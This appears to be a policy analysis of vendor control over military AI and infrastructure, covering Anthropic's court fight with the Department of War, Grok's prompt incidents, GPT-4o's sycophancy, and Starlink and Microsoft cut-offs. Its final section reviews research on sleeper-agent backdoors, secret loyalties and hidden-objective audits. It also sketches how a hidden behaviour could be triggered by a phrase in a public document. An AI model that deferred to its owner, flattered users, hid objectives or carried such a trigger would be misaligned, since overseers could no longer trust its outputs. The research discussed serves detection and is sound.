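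The vendors' terms also differ, so officials can choose between them. If OpenAI's classifiers blocked a questionable task, an official could try xAI's model or Google's, whose filters Google has reportedly agreed to adjust. OpenAI's stricter terms therefore protect people only when officials use OpenAI's models.

Using more vendors protects better against a secret order, which would need accomplices at every company, than against a president who acts openly and claims the law allows it.

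If every vendor accepted the same any-lawful-use term without further limits, none would have contractual grounds to object to a lawful but abusive use. Identical terms could still protect the public if they were strict, because officials could not turn to a more permissive vendor. Congress could impose such limits on all vendors by law, but had not done so when Google signed in April.

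## Anthropic v. Department of War: what a vendor can do to a deployed model

Defense Secretary Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the department's AI work, wrote that the company could switch Claude off or change its behaviour while troops were relying on it, and the department gave this as its main reason. If a vendor could do that on a classified network, a chief executive who wanted to help a coup would already have the means. Anthropic sued, and the government had to defend the claim in court.

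### From the ultimatum to the designation

On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused two days later. On 27 February, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, and a little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on X. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government later conceded that no statute allowed such a broad ban.

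Michael's four-page memo came afterwards, dated 2 March, and Hegseth made the formal determination the next day. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the letter, Michael emailed Amodei about contract language and wrote that "we are very close here". Judge Rita Lin found this hard to reconcile with the memo, which called the company hostile. The memo was the only analysis of the risk in the government's file.

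Hegseth relied on two laws. The older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the defense secretary keep suspect suppliers out of national security systems. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and any challenge under it goes directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one before Lin in California and one in the D.C. Circuit.

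### What Michael alleged

Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude, or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", if it felt that the military had crossed the company's red lines. He also warned of drift, meaning that the model could "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic. Finally, he claimed that the department would depend on an opaque system that was controlled by "a hostile party" and might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

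He backed these up with complaints about Anthropic's conduct. He wrote that the company had demanded a role in approving operational decisions. He later explained that its leaders had said at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of their limits. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, and the contractor as Palantir. Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop it.

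A commander who has to phone a supplier during an operation has a real problem, and the department could reasonably have refused to buy on those terms. But these complaints concern what Anthropic might want to do, and Michael's memo did not explain how the company could technically do it.

### What the court learned about a deployed Claude

Anthropic answered with declarations from its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, and its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy. They said that Anthropic supplies the model to the department or to a prime contractor and has no further access to it. The deployed model is static, so its weights don't change as analysts use it. Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see the prompts. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, includes a monitoring program that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the program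 cannot block a request or affect an answer.

To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one. It cannot patch Claude the way a software company patches an operating system. Before the new model replaces the old one, the cloud host and the department test its security and evaluate its behaviour. They give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with people's answers and model baselines. Anthropic does not run or supervise these evaluations, and the department decides when a new version goes into service.

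Lin treated these facts as undisputed because the government offered no evidence against them. The account came from executives of a company trying to win a lawsuit, so it is weaker evidence than an independent inspection. But the department controls the networks and had good reason to contradict Anthropic if it could. Its lawyers instead relied on Ramasamy's description of the testing. The department had also been auditing its existing Anthropic software for malicious or unintended intrusions, and it never told the court it had found any.

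The claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation therefore failed, and the government stopped defending it. The claim about drift also failed, because a static model does not learn from new data. Its answers can still become less useful as the world changes, and they can change if an integrator rewrites the system prompt or sends the model different documents, but none of this gives Anthropic any control.

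The claim about hidden biases and backdoors is harder to dismiss, partly because "backdoor" has two meanings. One is a channel through which the vendor can reach the model, which the undisputed facts rule out. The other is a hidden response that the vendor trains into the model and that appears only on a certain cue. This kind requires no access after delivery. The government's lawyers fell back on this second possibility, arguing that a new version might arrive with an unapproved change that was hard to detect. At a hearing on 30 July, they described AI models as "staggeringly enormous and opaque", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

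Lin replied that the department tests every version before using it, and that the government had given her no evidence that the tests would miss such a change. Her conclusion was fair on the evidence she had, but it does not show that the tests work. Auditors who could only query a model have mostly failed to detect a loyalty planted in it. Tests using prompts that resemble ordinary military work would probably do worse, because those prompts aren't designed to look for one.

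The government's behaviour suggests that it did not much fear a planted backdoor. Its lawyers told Lin that the § 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a military national security system, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Writing that software would give a backdoored model an excellent opportunity to harm the armed forces. In April, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, Anthropic's newest model at the time. Lin cited those talks as a reason to doubt that the government saw the company as a saboteur.

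### What the vendor still controls

A static model can still behave very differently from one request to the next, because its fixed weights can make it treat some subjects differently from others. Suppose a vendor's chief executive had a model trained to summarise intelligence honestly unless the reports concerned a particular general. The model would pass any test that did not mention the general, and nobody at the company would need to access or alter it again.

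The vendor might even be able to choose when the hidden behaviour starts. Palantir's Maven draws on the open web, so a prearranged phrase in a public document could conceivably reach the model and trigger the behaviour. An air gap would not necessarily keep the phrase out, since classified networks also take in outside material. Nobody has accused Anthropic of anything like this, and it may be very hard to train a model to respond to such a precise cue without side effects that users would notice.

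This kind of leverage is inflexible, however, because the plotter would have to guess months ahead which people and units would matter, and could not correct a mistake after delivery. Someone who had prepared Claude in 2025 to help with a coup in late 2026 would have found that the department had moved most of its classified work to other models.

The vendor also decides what goes into the next version. Some of Anthropic's choices for Claude are public. The company has disabled help with making biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and it trains the model on a "constitution" of principles that include respect for privacy and political freedom. A department that wants up-to-date models has to keep accepting choices like these from some vendor. The vendor could also plant something in any new version, though the department can test for it with each delivery.

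A vendor can also refuse to supply the next version. The old one would keep working, so the customer would fall behind over months while it looked for another supplier. Refusing could help the vendor in a contract negotiation, but it would be little use to someone trying to seize power in a week.

Lin's findings apply only to Anthropic and to copies of Claude on the department's systems. People at a cloud host or an integrator may still have access after delivery, and they are much better placed than Anthropic to do what Michael feared it would do. If OpenAI can update its classifiers on the classified network, as it says, the department replaced a vendor that could not change its product after delivery with one that can. The President's June memorandum restricts such changes but does not remove the ability to make them.

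### Why the two courts disagreed

The two laws define a supply chain risk in similar but not identical words, and the differences largely decided the cases.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
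| To what end | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise degrade" the system | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" the product or its information |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2 votes to 1, 25 September 2026 |

Lin read § 3252 as a law against covert acts such as hacking or inserting malicious code, not against openly insisting on a contract term. She found no reason to suspect that Anthropic would move from arguing to sabotage. She pointed out that many suppliers of military software could hide an unwanted function in an update, and the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and publicly explained its refusal.

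She also faulted how Hegseth made the decision. The law required him to determine that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and to discuss the alternatives in his notices to Congress. He stated the conclusion, but the record contains no discussion of any alternative. An obvious one was to use the normal purchasing rules to stop buying Claude, which Anthropic had offered to help with. The government replied that this would not deal with Anthropic's role as a subcontractor, but Michael's memo had not mentioned that problem.

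In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the other designation. The majority reasoned that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. In the statute's words, the company could "manipulate" the product's design or operation to "deny" its function. The majority did not think a bad motive was necessary, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny).

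Anthropic had told the court it had no back door or remote kill switch. The majority answered that the company still shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". This is consistent with Lin's findings about deployed models. It also correctly describes how the armed forces buy AI, because a department that wants the newest models depends on whoever trains them.

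The majority's reasoning is weaker where it moves between contract terms and training. The limits Hegseth wanted removed were purely contractual, while the refusals came from the model or its safeguards. The CDC refusals described in Lin's order involved the commercial version of Claude, so they are fairly weak evidence that Claude Gov would fail in combat.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the department, made the more general objection that Lin's ruling gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). A company willing to lose a contract over a limit might one day train that limit into its model. The department can't easily check for this, so it has some reason to prefer suppliers that want no limits. But a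 supplier with a hidden purpose would also accept any contract term it was offered.

At the argument in May, Katsas worried that Claude was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both descriptions fit ChatGPT and Grok equally well, so they would justify careful testing of every model on a classified network. They do not explain why excluding one company would make the others safer.

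### The dissent and the request for rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, which include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and so covers only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, the law does not cover a contractor that is open about the restrictions it enforces, even if the government dislikes them, so Anthropic fell outside the definition. The case summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* wrongly reports that she thought Anthropic fell within it.

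The statutory text supports each side in part. Congress used broader words in 2018 than in the older law, which favours Katsas, and the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But if "manipulate" covers any deliberate design choice that stops a product from doing something, most of the other verbs in the list are unnecessary, which favours Henderson. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress's statements pointed to different threats.

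The judges also disagreed about why the government had acted. Lin found that officials wanted to punish Anthropic for criticising them in public. The D.C. Circuit majority found that Hegseth had excluded the company because it refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because it supported AI regulation.

On the question of notice, Lin held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the designation took effect, while the majority accepted a chance to respond afterwards. The department sent its supporting material on 19 March and reaffirmed the designation on 3 June. Anthropic then filed a second petition to make sure the court could review that decision too (Foretek (2026), in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*).

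Because the two designations are separate, Lin's ruling against one did not lift the other, and Claude remains excluded from the department's supply chain. On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the majority's reading gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or a bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported that a week later the former defense secretary and CIA director Leon Panetta, former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians urged the full court to rehear the case.

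The D.C. Circuit had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that had sided with the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and Anthropic could still lose after a rehearing.

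### The government's power over a vendor that refuses

The evidence in the case shows the government's power over a vendor more clearly than the vendor's power over the government. Claude's position on classified networks did not protect Anthropic. If the government's measures stood, the company expected to lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and billions of dollars in 2026 alone. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it.

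Every major vendor trains its models to refuse some requests. Under the majority's reading, any such refusal could count as manipulating a product to deny its function, which would let a defense secretary choose which companies to exclude. The secretary must still determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But the majority accepted Hegseth's preference for "a clean break" over a detailed inquiry into how each contractor used Claude. When the same court declined in April to suspend the designation, it said it would not lightly override the department's judgment during an active military conflict. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

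This matters for the proposal to train models to refuse to help overthrow a civilian government. A secretary who disliked such a refusal could designate the vendor and order its model replaced. Replacing a model takes months, so a trained refusal might still obstruct a sudden coup, but a government that planned ahead could remove the model first, citing national security.

The ruling also gives vendors a reason to say less about what their models will refuse. Anthropic published its restrictions and publicly defended them, which gave the department something to object to. A company that had trained a secret loyalty into its model would say nothing about it and sign the contract. Both laws would plainly cover the secret loyalty, but no one could apply them until someone discovered it.

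## Grok, Starlink and Microsoft: vendors that changed or withdrew a service

In Anthropic's lawsuit, the government produced no evidence that the company could alter or cut off Claude on a military network. Other vendors have altered or cut off services that customers were already using, reportedly even during a battle. Most of these cases involve public chatbots, email or satellite links, so they are only indirect evidence about models inside a government.

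A customer may not notice that a model has changed and may keep using it, whereas the loss of a service is obvious at once, even if the customer may not know who caused it.

### Grok's instructions in 2025

xAI runs a version of its chatbot Grok on X, the social media platform Elon Musk also owns, where anyone can tag it in a post and get a public reply. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed this bot's system prompt so that it would give a particular answer on a political topic, according to xAI's statement, which Gizmodo quoted. For a few hours that day, Grok answered unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, where Musk was born. One of the people who noticed ran the account of a baseball podcast and had asked for a shortstop's statistics (404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025)).

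The next day, xAI called the change unauthorised and said whoever made it had bypassed its review of prompt changes. It did not name the person. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported that xAI promised new checks on what employees could do to the prompt. The company also began publishing Grok's system prompts online.

xAI had given much the same explanation in February, The Decoder (2025) pointed out. That time, an instruction had told Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Users found it because Grok mentioned it in the reasoning it showed them. The February instruction is the closest public example of a model being told to protect named people, and it took one employee and one line of text. It was also very easy to find.

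The July incident was worse and lasted longer. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI added a line to its published instructions telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, an update to another part of the software also restored some instructions that xAI had stopped using. Grok began posting antisemitic comments and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI noticed the next morning, but the update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*).

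xAI then tested the instructions separately to find out which had caused the trouble, and published three of them, which Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, reproduced. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend the politically correct. The other two look almost harmless. They asked Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering and to reply in an engaging way, like a human. In a thread that already contained hate speech, Grok joined in.

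xAI blamed the old instructions, while Czopek and NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) drew attention to the new one, which xAI removed on 8 July. Both may have contributed. Anyone could read the new line online, but the old ones had come in by a different route. Publishing a system prompt therefore helps outsiders only if the published text is everything the model receives.

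Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models do not "precisely understand their system prompts". This makes editing a prompt an unreliable way to manipulate a model secretly. Whoever edited Grok's prompt in May probably did not want it to bring up South Africa in answers about baseball, but the model applied the instruction so broadly that people noticed. A more careful editor with time to test the wording would probably do better.

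xAI announced its Pentagon award on 14 July, six days after it disabled the bot (Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon*). The incident evidently did not stop the department from making the award, but the department must have been preparing it for more than six days, so the timing does not show that officials had considered the incident and dismissed it.

The following day xAI disclosed a different problem, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). When users asked its newest model, Grok 4, for its opinion on a subject, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that xAI had built it, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could agree. xAI did not say that anyone had told Grok 4 to do this, and it responded by adjusting the prompt. A model can apparently come to defer to its owner without anyone planning it. This would make deliberate loyalty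 harder to prove, because the company could say that the model had picked up the habit by itself.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The update unintentionally made the model flatter users and encourage their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company could see by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong, and it edited the system prompt late that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours even on machines it controlled.

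The flattery came from how OpenAI trained the model. After a model's initial training, OpenAI has it answer many prompts, scores the answers using several reward signals, and adjusts the model to produce more of the answers that score well. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model handled memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

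The results of OpenAI's automated tests before the launch were good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them, and none of the launch tests measured flattery. OpenAI didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had said too little. A customer who relied on those notes would not have known what to look for. OpenAI has since added tests for flattery to its launch process and promised to hold back models that behave badly, even when the evidence is partly a matter of judgment.

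OpenAI built the model, chose the training signals and ran the tests, but still did not know what it was releasing, and a government buyer knows less than OpenAI did. People noticed the problem within days because it affected ordinary conversations with a huge number of users. If the update had flattered only one official, or slanted only answers about one general, it would probably have lasted much longer.

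### Which changes could have reached a government version

The prompt changes of February, May and July 2025 applied to Grok's public service, so they would not automatically have affected a separately hosted copy. Anyone able to edit the government version's prompt could make a similar change, but fewer people would see the result, and they could not post screenshots of sensitive work on X.

Grok 4's tendency to look up Musk's opinions did not come from a line in the prompt, so it could more easily carry over to other deployments. A government copy with the same weights might have behaved the same way if it could search the web. Without a search tool, it could have relied on what it had learned about Musk in training. xAI addressed the behavior with a new prompt, which would not have helped a customer using its own prompt until someone copied the correction into it.

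Grok could also bring outside material into government work. When the War Department announced its agreement with xAI in December 2025, it promised GenAI.mil users real-time information from X. The department's announcement of Grok's launch on the portal in August 2026 lists features such as saved projects and several reasoning modes, but not real-time information from X. If the military version has that feature, a change in which posts X supplies could affect an analyst's summary even with no change to the model.

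The GPT-4o update changed the model's weights, so it could have reached a government cloud only if OpenAI had released it there as a new version and the host had installed it. Microsoft keeps each released version fixed, which would have protected agencies that were using an older one. Reversing the update would have been slower on a separate network, because OpenAI would have had to ask the host or the department to restore the old model. On its own service, OpenAI needed a day to restore it.

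OpenAI might also have taken longer to notice the problem, which it caught partly by watching how people used the model. Fortune (2026) reported that ChatGPT Mil keeps data inside its own environment and does not use it to train OpenAI's models. That protects military information, but if OpenAI cannot see how officers use the model, the department has to monitor that use itself.

### Starlink over Kherson

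Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, connected Ukrainian units on the battlefield after Russia's invasion in February 2022. In late September that year, Musk told a senior engineer in California to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, which Ukraine was trying to retake, three people familiar with the order told Reuters (2025). Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Drones watching Russian forces lost connection, and long-range artillery units that depended on Starlink to aim struggled to hit their targets.

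A Ukrainian military official said the outage ruined an attempt to surround Russian troops in the town of Beryslav. Ukraine later took the town. A signals specialist stationed in the region remembered an outage of several hours, while a drone expert remembered one of several days.

SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not identify any errors. Musk did not respond to Reuters, but had written a few months earlier that "We would never do such a thing". The three people who described the order are anonymous, and only one gave an exact date, 30 September. But their account fits those of people who lost their connections near the front, and a general denial does little to weaken it. Musk probably gave the order, although his motive is less certain. The three believed he feared that Ukrainian advances would provoke Russia into using nuclear weapons, a fear that some senior American officials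 shared.

People often confuse this episode with one in Crimea that same month. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk said he had switched off coverage there to prevent an attack on Russian ships. Musk replied that there had never been coverage there and that he had refused a request to provide it. Isaacson conceded that his account was flawed.

Soldiers near Kherson could see that their Starlink terminals had stopped working, but not why. The cause could have been a technical fault or sabotage, since Russia had disrupted another satellite operator earlier in the war. Ukrainian officials made panicked calls to the Pentagon and learned very little. Almost three years passed before Reuters reported that Musk had ordered the shutdown. A plotter who needed certain units to lose contact for one night could benefit from the same confusion.

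Carrying out the order also took only a handful of engineers. Some employees were shocked, but they complied. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about AI replacing the people who might refuse to take part in a coup. Here, the company's existing controls already meant that few people could refuse.

Ukraine could do little about it. Its officials praised Starlink in public over the following months, and in mid-2023 the Pentagon signed a contract to pay for the service there. By April 2025 Ukraine had received more than 50,000 terminals. A senior official told Reuters that the government was still looking for alternatives but that "it takes time, it takes money". In July 2025 a software fault took Starlink down around the world for several hours, and a Ukrainian commander reported that the entire front had lost service.

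### Microsoft's two cut-offs

In February 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. US sanctions generally forbid American companies to provide services to the people they name. In May, the Associated Press reported, citing staff at the court, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

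Microsoft gave a narrower account, saying that it had never stopped or suspended services to the court and had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection. Both accounts can be true, because an organisation can keep its service while one user is disconnected. Microsoft did not explain exactly who decided to disconnect Khan or who carried it out. When the United States sanctioned four of the court's judges in June, Microsoft said that they had kept their email and that it had changed its policies to protect customers in similar situations.

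Microsoft apparently had more discretion than the first disconnection suggested. The court was not reassured and later chose a European replacement for its Microsoft office software.

A few months later, Microsoft withdrew some services from a military customer on its own initiative. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with two Israeli publications, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft continued its other work for the ministry, including cybersecurity.

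Smith said that Microsoft had not looked at the ministry's content and had relied on its own business records. Those records supported parts of the Guardian's report, such as its account of how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands. Journalists had to tell Microsoft what to look for. A host therefore cannot enforce a ban on surveillance well while respecting its customers' privacy, but inspecting their files would give it much more power over them.

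The Guardian later reported that the unit had moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, weeks before Microsoft acted. The withdrawal probably caused the unit some expense and inconvenience, but the unit kept the recordings. Microsoft's refusal could not by itself end the surveillance, but it had some value because Microsoft made it publicly and gave a reason that other customers and governments could judge.

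### Cut-offs in 2026

By early 2026 Russian troops were using thousands of smuggled Starlink terminals, some on drones. By 31 January Ukraine had begun blocking terminals moving faster than 90 kilometres an hour, according to The Insider. On 2 February its defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a "white list", under which only registered terminals would work in Ukraine. SpaceX, which operates the network, cooperated. Musk had already posted that the steps against Russian use seemed to have worked.

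Russian units reported widespread disruption on 5 February. Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Fedorov, said that the Russians had "lost all control" and that assaults had stopped in many places, though as a Ukrainian official he had reason to stress the damage. bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* reported that Ukrainian units that had not registered their terminals in time also lost service. At first the government updated the list only once a day, according to Ukrinform's *Verified Starlink terminals operational as Russian access blocked*, so newly registered soldiers had to wait.

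The list gave Ukraine a say in which Starlink terminals worked, which it had lacked in 2022, though SpaceX could still shut down the whole service. The list also created a new means of control inside Ukraine. Someone able to remove a brigade's terminals from it could cut off that brigade's service, and the removal would look like a registration mistake.

American officials tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release before they imposed the June export controls that led the company to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, one of the officials told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* reports that the other governments in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance were caught off guard.

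The order was aimed at foreigners, but parts of the NSA also lost Mythos 5. The agency had reportedly been using Mythos to test whether its own networks could withstand an attack. One of DiMolfetta's sources thought the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions under existing arrangements, which would limit the disruption.

Buying from two American vendors protects a foreign customer from a dispute with one company, but not from restrictions imposed by the American government. On 26 June, OpenAI said it was limiting its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers approved by the Trump administration, at the administration's request. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI objected to making this "the long-term default" and expected a wider release within weeks. For about two weeks before the announcement, an allied government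 that lost Anthropic's models could have turned to OpenAI. Afterwards, access to both companies' newest models depended on decisions in Washington.

| Case | Who decided | How long it lasted | What the customer could do | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink near Kherson, 2022 | Musk, by Reuters' account | Hours to days | Almost nothing | The Pentagon began paying for the service |
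| Khan's email, 2025 | The US imposed sanctions; Microsoft and the court discussed the disconnection | No known restoration | Move to Proton Mail | Microsoft changed its policy |
| Israeli military unit, 2025 | Microsoft | No known restoration | Move its data, which it had already done | Microsoft kept its other work for the ministry |
| Russian use of Starlink, 2026 | Ukraine and SpaceX | Continuing when reported | Ukrainian units could register their terminals | Ukraine gained a say in who could connect |
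| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | The Commerce Department; Anthropic extended the cut-off to all users | 18 days for most users | Use older or rival models | The government withdrew the controls |

The harm depended mostly on whether the customer had an alternative. Khan needed only a new email account, and the Israeli unit had weeks to move its files. The troops near Kherson had only minutes and no comparable network to switch to. A planning staff that lost its language model would probably fall between these cases, because its officers could still telephone each other and read the reports themselves, though much more slowly.

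### One owner for Grok, Starlink and the rockets

On 2 February 2026, the day Fedorov announced the white list, SpaceX said it had bought xAI (O'Brien, 2026). xAI had already merged with X, so one company now owns a frontier model on American military networks, a large social media platform, the satellite links that Ukraine's army depends on, and the rockets that launch many American government satellites. The military version of Grok now carries the name Starshield, SpaceX's brand for government customers.

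Musk has unusual control over SpaceX. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reported that he held 85.1% of the votes before the company sold shares to the public. According to SpaceX's amended prospectus, the *S-1/A*, his shares alone let him elect a majority of the board, and he can elect the rest as long as he holds most of the combined votes. The company also planned to use exemptions from some Nasdaq governance rules. Directors who objected to an order like the one in 2022 could resign or go to court, but Musk could replace them.

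Common ownership of Grok and SpaceX makes it harder for the government to punish the company if someone finds a hidden loyalty in Grok. It doesn't make such a loyalty easier to plant, because Grok would still have to pass the department's tests. The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic because OpenAI and xAI were ready to take over the work. It could drop Grok as well, but it would still need SpaceX for launches and satellite communications, and Musk could negotiate over both together.

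Musk has made a similar threat before. In 2025, after Trump threatened his companies' government contracts during a public quarrel, Musk said he would decommission the spacecraft that carries American astronauts. NASA's lawyers felt obliged to examine whether the remark counted as notice that SpaceX was ending its contract, two people told Reuters. Musk soon retracted it. Lori Garver, a former NASA deputy head, said afterwards that the government needed "some contractual assurances" that Musk would not cut off its services.

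SpaceX also depends on the US government, which accounts for about a fifth of its business, according to Semafor, and issues the licences it needs to launch its rockets. This mutual dependence gives both sides good reason to settle an ordinary dispute. It gives less protection if Musk and a president want the same thing, because neither then has any reason to use that leverage against the other.

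An agency that replaced Grok with a rival's model might still rely on SpaceX. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, Axios reported. A dispute between the two companies could make Claude slower or harder to reach for an agency that uses it through Anthropic's commercial service, even though the agency had chosen only Anthropic as its supplier. A copy of Claude on the government's own machines would keep running if the arrangement ended, and the arrangement does not let SpaceX change Claude's behaviour.

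## Finding hidden behaviour in a delivered model

Public use revealed Grok's strange answers and GPT-4o's flattery. A classified network has no public users, so the customer would have to use testing to find a secret loyalty or a hidden response to a particular phrase, ideally before putting the model into service.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues gave language models a harmful behaviour that appeared only when the prompt contained a certain cue. The models otherwise behaved normally, and several kinds of safety training failed to remove the behaviour, as Microsoft (2026) recounts.

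Anthropic then built a probe to detect when these models were misbehaving. The probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a request. More than 99% of the time, it gave a higher score to a request that triggered the harmful behaviour than to one that did not, and building it did not require knowing the cue. But the probe can react only when the model's input contains the cue. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore treats finding the cue and detecting misbehaviour as different problems. An agency could use a probe to monitor a model in service, but the probe would not reveal the hidden behaviour to a tester who never typed the cue.

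### Four teams and one hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward model (the program that scores its answers during training) and to conceal that aim. Four teams of human investigators with different degrees of access then examined the model without knowing what it was hiding. Three teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The fourth, which apparently had neither the model's weights nor its training data, did not.

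Access probably explains much of the difference. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* notes that tools for breaking a model's activations down into recognisable concepts could recover the objective, while asking the model about it directly never worked. But only one team failed, so the effect of access cannot be separated from that team's skill or luck.

A government that rents a hosted model has about as much access as the team that failed. Its testers can send prompts and read answers, but the vendor or the cloud host holds the weights, and the vendor keeps the training data.

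The objective in this experiment also left many clues. A reconstruction of the model, studied in *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026), had 52 related habits, any of which might have made an investigator suspicious. A loyalty to one general, by contrast, might affect only a handful of conversations in a year.

### Testing by asking questions

Later work suggests that testers without the weights can do better than the fourth team did. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours and had learned not to disclose it. One behaviour was a secret loyalty, a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated each version 16 times and ended each run with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs when the agent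 could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% when it had the best tool.

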